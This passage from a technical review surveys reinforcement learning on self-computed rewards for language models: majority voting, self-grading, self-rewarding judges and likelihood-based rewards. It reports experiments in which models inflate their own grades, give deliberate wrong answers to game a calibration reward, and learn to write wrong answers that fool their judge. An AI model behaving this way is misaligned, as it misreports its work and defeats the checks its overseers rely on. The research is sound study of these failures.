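For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834 divided by the square root of 0.842 × 0.831, or about 1.00. The estimates for the other models were also between 1.00 and 1.01, although the 95% intervals for the two Llama models had lower ends between 0.92 and 0.94. On average, the vote pushed the models in the same direction as an answer key would have.

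To separate the number of errors from their coherence, the researchers took the true rewards for one set of Qwen3-1.7B-Base solutions and deliberately flipped some of them. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other, they followed a rule that was the same for every problem, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the true-label update:

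| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

An estimate can exceed 1 through sampling error. Random flips only shrink the expected update. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size and still points in the right direction. When the shared rule flips about the same share of rewards, the update points slightly away from the right direction.

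Full training runs give some support to this. Rahman and colleagues replaced the true labels on a fraction of their training problems with the model's most common wrong answer, which a wrong vote would usually give. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse at 50%. These wrong labels stayed fixed during training, though, so they couldn't all drift towards 0.

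Shared updates also help explain how TTRL could beat the initial vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* followed 134 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, none of them deliberately used for training. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them, and 20 steps of majority-vote training corrected 13 of those. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. Repeated sampling alone would have corrected about 7% of the wrong majorities, compared with the 20% observed, so learning on one problem had apparently improved the answers to others.

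### One update against many

These results compare the two updates only at a given point in training, and updates that agree at every point can still lead to different models. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems, one with votes and one with true labels. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch size didn't close a similar gap at step 10, so the difference probably isn't just noise that a larger batch would remove.

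The errors at different steps were only weakly related, but the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have in a random walk. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors at two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the true-label gradients.

The full runs lasted only 26 steps. Each step used 4,096 solutions, compared with 512 in the usual setups of both He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues, so the difference in training is smaller than the step counts suggest. Even so, the model had generated only about half as many solutions by the end as Shafayat and colleagues' model had when its peak began. Entropy in the voting run also rose sharply after step 15. This might be an early stage of the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw, but nobody has continued such a run for longer while taking these measurements.

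The two accounts are mostly compatible. He and colleagues show that majority-vote training eventually fails on large datasets, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* shows that its individual updates are good early in training. Both can be true if errors are specific to each problem at first and later become shared across problems. Answering 0 to every problem is a very coherent error, because every vote for 0 rewards the same habit. Error coherence explains this kind of collapse better than the convergence theorem does, because under the theorem each problem settles on its own answer.

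They do disagree about what happens to a problem with a wrong majority. The theorem assumes that every update makes the majority answer more likely, while the batch measurements suggest that other problems in the batch often outweigh a wrong vote. The check by He and colleagues can't settle this because they trained on one problem at a time, with no others in the batch. They also disagree about data. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* recommends fresh and varied problems because errors may build up when a model sees the same ones repeatedly. But in the dataset-size test, the stable runs were the ones that repeated a few problems hundreds of times. Vanishing advantages could explain that, in which case repetition is safe only because little training is left to do.

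Measuring error coherence throughout a run that ends in collapse would settle the question. Researchers could train a model on a large dataset for 1,000 steps or more and save checkpoints often. At each checkpoint, they would compute the vote's errors on the same labelled problems, then measure how well the errors align across problems and across checkpoints. They should include problems where every sample is wrong. The main comparisons in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* leave these out because an answer key gives no gradient on them to compare with the vote's. The vote can still push the model towards a shared wrong answer on these problems. When the paper included all the problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine stayed near 1, but the part of the vote's update at right angles to the true-label update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true-label update's length.

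If error coherence rises before accuracy falls, the two accounts are compatible, and a developer could treat the rise as a warning. If accuracy collapses while the errors remain unaligned, something else is causing the failure and error coherence is the wrong thing to monitor. A rough version of this test, which needs no labels, is to count how often the same answer wins the vote on unrelated problems. In the run where the model answered 0 to every science question, that count must have risen before step 846, and it would be useful to know how early.

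## Rewarding the model's own grades

Unlike a majority vote, a grade can serve as the reward for an essay or a long piece of work by an AI agent. Researchers have used a model's grades of its own work as rewards in two ways.

In one design, the model writes an answer followed by a grade, and training reinforces both, so it can raise the reward directly by making high grades more likely. In the other design, the model grades the answer in a separate pass, and training reinforces only the answer. Training still changes how the model grades, but only because grading and answering use the same parameters.

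### When the grade is part of the output

Suppose a model answers a question and then grades its answer 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the grade is the reward. The average reward is 0.75, so outputs that end in a 1 get an advantage of +0.25 and outputs that end in a 0.5 get −0.25. The update makes a grade of 1 more likely whatever the answer was. It also reinforces the answers that came before a 1, which helps only if the grades already correlate with quality.

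If the answer and the grade count as one output, there is no scorer shift. An output that ends in a grade of 1 earns a reward of 1 both before and after training, so the reward meets the assumption behind Williams's proof, and holding the score constant changes nothing. The problem is that the policy writes the number it is rewarded for, so a given answer's score rises only because the policy learns to write a higher number after it.

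Africa and Ting prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy in a more general setting. They distinguish the *intended reward*, which depends on the true state of the world, from the *implemented reward*, which depends only on what the system observes and lies between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions:

- One action, $a_w$, manipulates the observation and always earns the full reward of 1.
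- Any action $a$ that works on the task earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Manipulating at every step earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the highest possible total. An agent that works on the task for one step earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best total reward the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

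$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

With $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, manipulating is worth 10 and working on the task is worth at most 9.8.

For a self-grading model, the manipulating action is to write any answer and give it a grade of 1. Honest grades for imperfect work average less than 1, so honest grading gets less reward. The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, which make manipulation reliable, always available and without penalty. The lemma also doesn't imply that the answers will get worse, because an excellent answer graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1.

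### The self-grading experiment

Africa and Ting expect wireheading in practice when the model can influence how its reward is measured, keeps that influence from round to round, and continues to earn more by using it than by working honestly. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of each task. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three set-ups:

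| Set-up | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade set-up rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control set-up, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summarisation when the grade determined the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't.

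More than half of the inflation therefore occurred without any reward for high grades. Some of it may not be overconfidence. Accuracy on this task is a ROUGE score, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary, so a good summary in different words can score well below the grade it deserves. The difference of about 0.37 between the two set-ups is better evidence, because both use the same scales.

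On film reviews, Selfgrade inflation was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that the incentive to manipulate grades is stronger on ambiguous tasks, where honest work has a lower expected reward. A simpler possibility is that grades had less room to inflate. If a model is right 80% of the time and grades can't exceed 1, inflation can't exceed 0.2.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting think that capable models may treat good work and manipulation as sources of reward that add together. But the grade is the only reward in this set-up, so a correct answer adds nothing unless it makes a high grade more likely. Training may have left the model's existing arithmetic skill mostly intact, which would fit the lemma.

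The design makes grade inflation about as easy as possible. The grade is a short number, the update acts on it directly, and nothing in the training checks it. The experiment is good evidence that small models will inflate their grades when it is this easy, but it doesn't show that they would find a less obvious way to do so.

### When a wrong answer pays

One way to prevent this is to check the answer and reward the model for grading it accurately. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give an answer and state a probability $c$ that it is right. A program compares the answer with a known solution, and the reward is $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. Always claiming certainty is no longer the best strategy, because confident mistakes are heavily penalized. But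 a badly chosen rule lets the model cheat in another way, by giving a wrong answer on purpose so that its low confidence is accurate.

The Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate stated probabilities are, can show how this happens. Add a reward of 1 for being right, and give the Brier penalty a weight of $k$:

$$f(c) = 1 - k(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -kc^2$$

If the model has a probability $p$ of being right and honestly reports a confidence of $c = p$, its average reward is $p - k\,p(1-p)$. If it instead writes gibberish and reports a confidence near 0, its reward is about 0.

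| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, $k=1$ | Honest attempt, $k=2$ | Deliberate wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

With $k = 2$, the model earns more by giving up than by trying on every question where it has less than an even chance of being right. With $k = 1$, giving up never earns more. Tan and colleagues prove a simple test for rules under which honest reporting is optimal. Such a rule never rewards deliberate mistakes if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to 0. The rule passes this test with $k = 1$, where both earn 0, and fails it with $k = 2$, where a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

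They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both rules on a set of questions about supplied texts, after removing two of the texts for each question at random. Its accuracy afterwards was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier rule, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier rule, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The relative loss with $k = 2$ was largest on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The same rule reduced accuracy almost to zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems. It had no clear effect on BigMath, another set, even though the model was right on only about 32% of the hard problems there and so had the same incentive to give up. A model can therefore have an incentive to cheat and not act on it, so one run without problems doesn't show that a rule is safe.

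By the end of training, a model trained with a hackable reward rule sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user may prefer that to a bad guess, but the rule would have given a made-up answer the same reward. The model could not change the check on its answers in these experiments, so outside labels don't make up for a badly designed reward.

### Grading in a separate pass

In the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, the rewarded output doesn't include the grade. The model grades four of its own responses, and training then favours the highest-graded response over the lowest-graded one. If the grades are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model later becomes more lenient and gives the same responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, the best and worst responses stay the same, so the training data don't change. If leniency pushes several responses up to the limit of 5, some grades tie, and the method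 discards pairs with equal grades. Uniform inflation is therefore mostly harmless here. A judge that ranks responses badly, for example by preferring longer ones, is a much bigger problem.

Since a higher average mark may only reflect leniency, researchers who want to measure the judge itself need rankings that the model didn't produce. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts and responses. They trained Llama 2 70B on 1,630 grading examples and kept another 541 for testing. The table shows how often the model put two responses in the same order as people did, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo:

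| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before any grading examples | 65.1% | |
| After the human-based examples | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

Most of the improvement in judging came from the first set of grading examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered to agree with human rankings. Two rounds of self-rewarding added three percentage points without any new grading examples, which is some evidence that learning to answer better can also make a model a better judge. But the wording of the grading prompt mattered much more. With a different five-point prompt, the untrained judge agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

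The answers also more than doubled in length between the second and fourth rows of the table. Automated judges tend to prefer long answers, so part of the higher win rate may be due to length. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, which suggests some of the improvement was real. They left open whether reward hacking could occur.

### Training the judge as well

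Smaller models have had less success with this method. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of it on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the answers nearly doubled in length. The length-corrected win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell back to 24.0%. The model's judgements were right on only about 60% of labelled pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges. The weaker Mistral-7B was right on about 50%, no better than chance. With a judge this inaccurate, more rounds of self-rewarding mostly add noise and whatever bias the judge has.

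Zhou and colleagues also compared the model's written judgements with the preferences implied by how training changed its response probabilities. Training on preference pairs makes some responses more probable than they were under the reference model and others less probable. If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another response to the same prompt, the implied preference is for the first. In Mistral-7B, the implied preference disagreed with the written judgement on about half of the pairs, the rate expected by chance.

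Their method trains the two judges to agree and uses only the pairs they agree on. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 10.8% to 24.9% for Mistral-7B. With preferences from a separate reward model, Mistral-7B reached only 15.9%.

Agreement between the judges alone isn't evidence of accuracy, since both could prefer the same bad answers. The method also penalizes length, because both judges are likely to favor longer answers. Results on RewardBench are better evidence of accuracy. On pairs where Mistral-7B-Instruct's two judges agreed, accuracy rose from round to round with the new method and fell with ordinary self-rewarding. The new method therefore seems to have made the judge more accurate as well as more consistent.

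Another successor, meta-rewarding, uses the same model as a "meta-judge" that evaluates its own judgements. This trains the model as a judge but adds no new information about what people prefer. The meta-judge may also share the judge's mistakes, so researchers still need human labels to check whether its corrections are right.

### More convincing wrong answers

A separate grading pass can fail badly even if the judge doesn't become more lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then judge whether its own answers were right. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. Training favoured answers the judge accepted over those it rejected. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

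Zhou tested whether the judge or the answers had changed by running a frozen copy of the original judge on wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the original judge was more likely to accept. This is the behaviour part of the rise in reward, as defined earlier, so a developer who measured only scorer shift would have missed most of the problem.

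The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The failure therefore probably came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training algorithm.

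The judge was also capable of grading more accurately, since Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it wasn't shown a proposed answer. But when shown an answer and told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Seeing a plausible answer seems to have made the model less likely to work out its own.

The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts, $P$, and the model's accuracy, $A$, can't exceed the model's error rate, $1 - A$. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, accuracy started at 84% and the gap reached only about nine points. Suppressing the reasoning is artificial, but it imitates an important case, in which the model works on problems it usually gets wrong. Developers are also least likely to have labels for such problems.

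Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B and five random seeds. Acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of the runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

If models are lenient towards their own work in particular, a different model would make a better judge. Raw acceptance rates can't settle this because some judges are stricter than others about everything. Zhou's results before training allow a rough correction, since two models each judged wrong answers from both:

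| Who wrote the wrong answers | Accepted by Qwen3-4B | Accepted by Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 35% | 54% |

Gemma's acceptance rate for wrong answers was 11 points higher than Qwen's on answers Qwen wrote and 19 points higher on answers Gemma wrote. These differences should be about the same if neither judge favoured its own answers. The extra eight points suggest a mild bias of about four points per model, but this is a rough estimate because the two rows use different samples of questions. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so models don't always grade their own answers leniently.

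Training makes the question more important, because it pushes the model toward whatever answers the judge will accept. After Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts, the share of its wrong answers that it accepted rose by 26 percentage points. The share rose by 25 and 20 points when two larger Qwen models judged the answers, by 15 with Gemma and by 9 with Llama. The smaller increases outside the Qwen family might indicate a family bias, although Gemma already accepted 76% before the training and had less room to rise. Most of these judges accepted considerably more wrong answers after the training, so using another model as the judge would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

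### Work that is easy to check

In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can make 23 as 3 × 5 + 8. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one takes a few steps of arithmetic. He et al. used 4,000 of these puzzles to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on their own verdicts on their answers. Each model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, checked whether it used the right numbers and reached the target, ending the check with "True" or "False".

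The model's own verdicts were almost certainly the training reward, and a program measured how accurate they were. The paper's description is slightly ambiguous, because one sentence mentions a ground-truth scoring function for "reward score computation", which might suggest that the program supplied the reward. But the paper also describes the self-verification reward as the proxy used during training and compares this run with a separate one trained on the true reward. It reports *reward accuracy* too, the share of rewards that match the truth, which would have been 100% throughout if the program had supplied the rewards.

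Reward accuracy fell until around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. He et al. interpret the fall as the policy trying to exploit the verifier. The true success rate kept rising during this time, and both models ended with higher validation accuracy than models trained on a confidence reward.

The recovery in reward accuracy is weak evidence that the verification improved. A verifier that accepted every expression would have a reward accuracy equal to the model's success rate, so reward accuracy can rise just because the answers improve. The verifier can't have accepted everything, though, because the model would have learned nothing from equal rewards. The rising success rate is the best evidence that the verdicts contained useful information.

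The model's ability to follow instructions also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts, the one that told it to reject missing or invalid expressions immediately and not to look for its own solution. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because the verifier follows a procedure that stays reliable as the policy improves. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but in this experiment a language model carried out the procedure, so the verdict depended on the model's parameters and the wording of the prompt. It is better to treat the reward as a self-computed signal for a task where self-grading is unusually easy.

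This may also explain why the result differs so much from Zhou's. The judge can check a Countdown expression from the expression alone, but when it sees only the final answer to a word problem, it has to solve the problem again or rely on whether the answer looks plausible. DeepSeek also used self-verification for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which He and colleagues cite in support of the idea while noting that the implementation is different.

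### Self-grading for agents

Developers also want to reward AI agents for long tasks that have no automatic check. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, a project by IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon University, trained Qwen3.6-27B to operate simulated apps by writing code. For each task, a judge model writes a list of criteria based on the instructions and on what the agent did in six attempts. It then marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion and identifies the steps responsible. If an attempt passes $p$ criteria and fails $f$, its reward is

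$$R = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

An attempt that passes six criteria and fails two earns 0.5. Steps the judge links to passes then get more of the credit in a successful attempt, and steps it links to failures get more of the blame in an unsuccessful one.

The usual judge was a frozen GPT-5.4. In one run, Gandhi and colleagues replaced it with the agent's own model. They measured success on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, with tests that the judge never saw. They also tried the agents on customer-service tasks in banking, which weren't part of the training:

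| Training signal | AppWorld, normal tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | Harder tasks, solved in all three tries | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 31.7% | 15.8% |
| Tests of the final result | 80.0% | 59.9% | 40.4% | 17.6% |
| The model's own grades | 81.1% | 61.0% | 36.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4's grades | 85.3% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 20.4% |

Training on the model's own grades improved it about as much as training on the tests did, and on normal tasks about three quarters as much as training on GPT-5.4's grades. The comparison with the tests somewhat favors the model's grades, because they gave separate credit to each step, while the tests gave a single pass or fail for a whole attempt. The agent trained on its own grades was also less consistent on the harder tasks, solving fewer of them in all three tries than the agent trained on tests.

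The method drops every criterion that all six attempts pass, which makes general leniency useless. If the judge passes everything, no criteria remain, every attempt earns 0, and the update has nothing to reinforce. The judge can also examine a detailed record of the agent's actions, which is closer to checking a Countdown expression than to judging an answer alone. A failed attempt that looks successful could still get a high reward, but this evidently didn't happen often enough to prevent real progress.

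This is some of the best evidence that self-grading can work on realistic tasks, because the final measurements don't depend on any model's grades. It is weaker evidence about stability, because training lasted 100 steps on 90 tasks, and some majority-vote runs improved for several hundred steps before they collapsed.

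## Rewarding the probability the model gives to a known answer

Many questions have a reference answer, but a program can't reliably mark responses by comparing them with it. A simple comparison would mark 1.6 as wrong when the reference is 8/5, or reject a correct explanation of a legal rule because it uses different words. Developers can instead reward the model's reasoning according to the probability the model gives to the reference answer after that reasoning. The model still computes the score, but the reference answer is supplied from outside the model.

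### Why a moving scorer can be useful here

With $z$ for the reasoning and $y^*$ for the reference answer, as before, let the reward be $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$. The average reward for a question $x$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

As with any reward that depends on $\theta$, the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]}_{\text{choice term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big]}_{\text{scorer term}}$$

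The choice term makes reasoning more likely if it leads to a high probability for $y^*$. The scorer term makes $y^*$ more likely after whatever reasoning the model wrote. The scorer term is the gradient of ordinary supervised learning, with the model's own reasoning added to the prompt.

When the reward was the log-probability of the model's own output, the scorer term averaged zero. Here $y^*$ comes from the dataset, so the term doesn't average zero, and it often improves the model. For example, if the model works through 17 × 24 correctly but then gives 408 a probability of only 0.2, a scorer shift that raises this probability to 0.7 is an improvement.

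Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, used this gradient in a method called latent reasoning optimisation (LaTRO), which adds a KL penalty on the reasoning. On GSM8K, LaTRO raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini from 72.9% to 87.6%, Mistral-7B from 47.8% to 67.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 80.1%. Supervised training on the dataset's worked solutions reached 75.8%, 57.2% and 73.2%, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the performance of both methods, because the researchers picked the checkpoints with the best test accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the models already answered well, no model gained more than 1.6 points.

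### Probability or log-probability

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriFree, a method that rewards the probability of the known answer instead of its logarithm. If only one string counts as correct, the average reward equals the model's chance of sampling that string. VeriFree then has the same average gradient as training against an answer key, but with less noise. For example, if the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly after some reasoning, VeriFree's reward for that reasoning is always 0.7, while an answer key gives a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. On a training question, VeriFree's average reward can therefore rise only if sampled accuracy rises too, which isn't guaranteed with confidence, voting or self-grading rewards.

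The two rewards treat bad reasoning differently. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. With log-probability, the scorer term still trains the model at full strength to write "6" after that reasoning. VeriFree multiplies this term by the probability of "6", which is low here. For an answer of one token with probability $p$, the push on its logit is $1-p$ with log-probability and $p(1-p)$ with probability:

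| Probability of the reference answer | Push with log-probability | Push with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Rewarding log-probability therefore pushes the model hardest toward the known answer when its reasoning points to a different one. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this encourages a mismatch between reasoning and answer.

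About 3,000 steps of VeriFree training on questions from many subjects raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate verifier model reached 65.9%. Accuracy rose along with the average probability the model gave the reference answer, with a correlation of 0.82. The run generated 128 solutions per step, or about 384,000 in total, more than Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote model had generated when its accuracy peaked. The models and data differed, but the comparison is some evidence that an outside target makes training more stable.

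VeriFree works poorly with long answers. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.29 per token, its total probability is about $10^{-56}$, and the model learns nothing from it. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead. Token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.54. Raising the first to 0.05 increases the average only to 0.55, whereas the product would grow fivefold. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, before training and 55.4% after RLPR. Using the likelihood of the whole answer as the reward lowered its score to 33.5%. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker and 49.4% for VeriFree.

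Yu and colleagues also used human judgements on 100 prompts to test whether the reward ranks correct responses above wrong ones. The reward did this better than a trained verifier model, even when a model with half a billion parameters computed the probabilities. But the responses came from a model that hadn't trained on this reward, so the test doesn't show whether the reward still ranks responses accurately once a model optimises for it.

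Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards under the same conditions. The table shows accuracy on MATH for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both when the model always takes the most probable token and when it samples:

| Training | Llama, most probable | Llama, sampled | Qwen, most probable | Qwen, sampled |
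|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 16.6% |
| Answer key | 42.7% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 57.4% | 47.3% |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| Supervised, with no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 18.3% | 12.0% |

When the models chose their most probable tokens, all the rewards did about equally well, so RLPR's advantage over VeriFree didn't carry over to short mathematical answers. Log-probability did worse with sampling because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. The last row is good evidence that the reasoning contributed to the improvement, because models trained on the answers alone didn't improve.

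### When the reasoning stops carrying information

A model can also learn to predict the reference answer regardless of what its reasoning says. Suppose training changes the probability of $y^*$ as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the reasoning | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Without the reasoning | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Contribution of the reasoning | 0.1 | 0 |

The reward triples, but the reasoning no longer contributes to the answer or explains it. The model answers this question correctly 90% of the time, so a user who only wants the answer may not mind. But if the model has memorised the answer, the training won't help with new questions.

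The scorer term can cause this directly, because it trains the model to give the same answer after both good and bad reasoning. That leaves little difference in reward for the choice term to use. If $y^*$ has a probability of about 0.9 after any reasoning, every sample earns nearly the same reward, and GRPO would magnify the tiny differences that remain. RLPR partly avoids this by dropping prompts on which the rewards vary little.

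Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a visible version of this problem on tasks with long answers. When they trained on mathematical proofs with log-probability as the reward, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. The average log-probability of the reference proof rose from −1.287 to −1.112 for Llama. Supervised training with no reasoning reached −1.113, so the reinforcement learning had in effect become supervised training. The same happened on Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

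The reason seems to be that, in the untrained models, longer reasoning went with a lower probability for the reference answer, so training favoured shorter reasoning. On short mathematical answers, the reasoning also shrank early on but then recovered. On proofs, a stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning prevented the shrinkage but made performance worse. Teaching the model beforehand to predict the proofs with reasoning present kept the reasoning longer, but the final score only matched that of supervised training.

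They suggest that long reasoning may take longer to train, or that a long answer gives the model enough room to work things out internally as it writes. They also note that Tang and colleagues, who used a related reward and trained for about ten times as long, eventually beat supervised training on long answers. The collapse may therefore be temporary if training continues long enough. It is easy to notice, whereas reasoning that stays long and looks sensible but contributes nothing would be harder to detect.

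### Subtracting a no-reasoning baseline

An obvious remedy is to reward only what the reasoning adds:

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y^* \mid x)$$

The result depends on which model supplies the baseline. In the example above, the reward changes as follows:

| Baseline model | Its probability for $y^*$ after training | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
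| Frozen original | 0.2 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Slowly updated copy, partway there | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Current model | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0 |

If the baseline is frozen, everything the model has learned since training began counts as a benefit of the reasoning. Using the current model as the baseline gives the right measurement, but if the gradient passes through it, training can raise the reward by making the model worse at answering without reasoning. If the answer's probability stayed at 0.3 with reasoning but fell to 0.03 without it, the reward would be 2.30, even though the model is no better at the task.

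In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) train a model on ordinary text by having it write a thought before predicting the next token. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the actual next token after the thought, minus the log-probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without the thought. After each step, the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model, so it would take about 700 steps to cover half the distance to a fixed target. They argue that the model would drift too far from a frozen baseline, while a baseline with no lag would push the reward towards zero and invite "degenerate strategies".

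However, the baseline cancels out of the updates as the paper defines them. RLP uses group-relative advantages, as GRPO does, and every thought in a group has the same baseline, so subtracting it leaves the advantages unchanged. The baseline makes the reported reward easier to interpret, but it can't prevent reward hacking through these updates. RLP protects against this more effectively by treating the score as a constant when computing gradients and updating only the thought tokens, so no gradient directly teaches the model to predict the text independently of the thought.

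RLPR subtracts a baseline, the score without reasoning, and sets any negative result to zero, which keeps the baseline from cancelling out when samples are compared. If four samples score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and the baseline is 0.4, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Samples that score below the baseline all get zero, even if some are better than others. Without the baseline, RLPR's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

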